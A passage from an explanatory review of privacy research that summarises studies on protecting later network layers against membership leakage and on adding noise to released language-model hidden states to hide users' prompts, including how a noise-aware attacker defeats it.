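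A third approach protects only some layers. Fang and Kim (2026), in *Decoupling Generalizability and Membership Privacy Risks in Neural Networks*, trained one image classifier on a full dataset and another on half of it. For each picture, they measured the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. If a layer responded only to general features, the distances should be similar for pictures that both models had trained on and pictures that only one had. The two groups' distances differed only in the last of four stages in ResNet classifiers, but began to differ in the third stage in a transformer-like design.

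Fang and Kim's defence freezes the earlier layers, resets the later ones and retrains those with an existing privacy method. Protecting a whole network can reduce its accuracy. RelaxLoss, a method that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, lowered test accuracy on TinyImageNet from 54.58% to 47.57% when applied to every layer. Fang and Kim report that retraining only the later layers gives higher accuracy with similar or better privacy, and takes less than half as many passes through the data. Retraining just the final layer did not reduce the leak effectively.

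The frozen layers may not be entirely safe, since a distance computed over a whole layer can miss a signal along one direction. All these experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show which layers of a language model would need protection.

### Noise on released hidden states

Some systems store hidden states or send them to other computers, and an obvious precaution is to add random noise first. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested how well the noise protects users' prompts, which is a different problem from hiding training data. The attacker receives a noisy hidden state and tries to pick the right prompt from about 50,000 candidates.

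Bell tested 1,536 settings, varying the amount and shape of the noise across 32 layers in five models. A setting counted as moderately useful if the model's top prediction for the next token stayed the same at least half the time, and as moderately private if the best attacker found the right prompt at most half the time. No setting met both standards. Still none did when Bell lowered the usefulness standard to 20% agreement, and only three did at 10%.

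Noise can look effective against a weak attacker. On Mistral-7B, Bell concentrated the noise along directions that separate prompts but matter little for predictions. An attacker using ordinary distance then found the right prompt only 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for other noise with a similar effect on predictions. But an attacker who knew the shape of the noise and used Mahalanobis distance, which gives little weight to the noisy directions, found the right prompt every time.

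Bell also proves a limit for noise that changes the model's predictions by at most K, a first-order estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Among all shifts in the hidden state whose own effect on predictions is below a bound ρ, at least one satisfies

squared Mahalanobis distance ≥ ρ² d / (2K)

where d is the number of entries in the hidden state. In wider models, some shifts are therefore easier to detect at the same cost in predictions. The theorem doesn't say that real prompts differ along those shifts, so the 1,536 tests are more direct evidence about practice.

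Changing the model's design worked better than changing the noise. Bell trained small language models that predict the next token from a narrow part of the hidden state and keep other information in the rest, where noise harms predictions less. One of these models met both standards. However, the design made predictions worse, with a loss of 5.80 to 6.08, depending on the version, compared with 4.23 for an ordinary model of the same size. Perplexity rose from about 69 to between 330 and 440.
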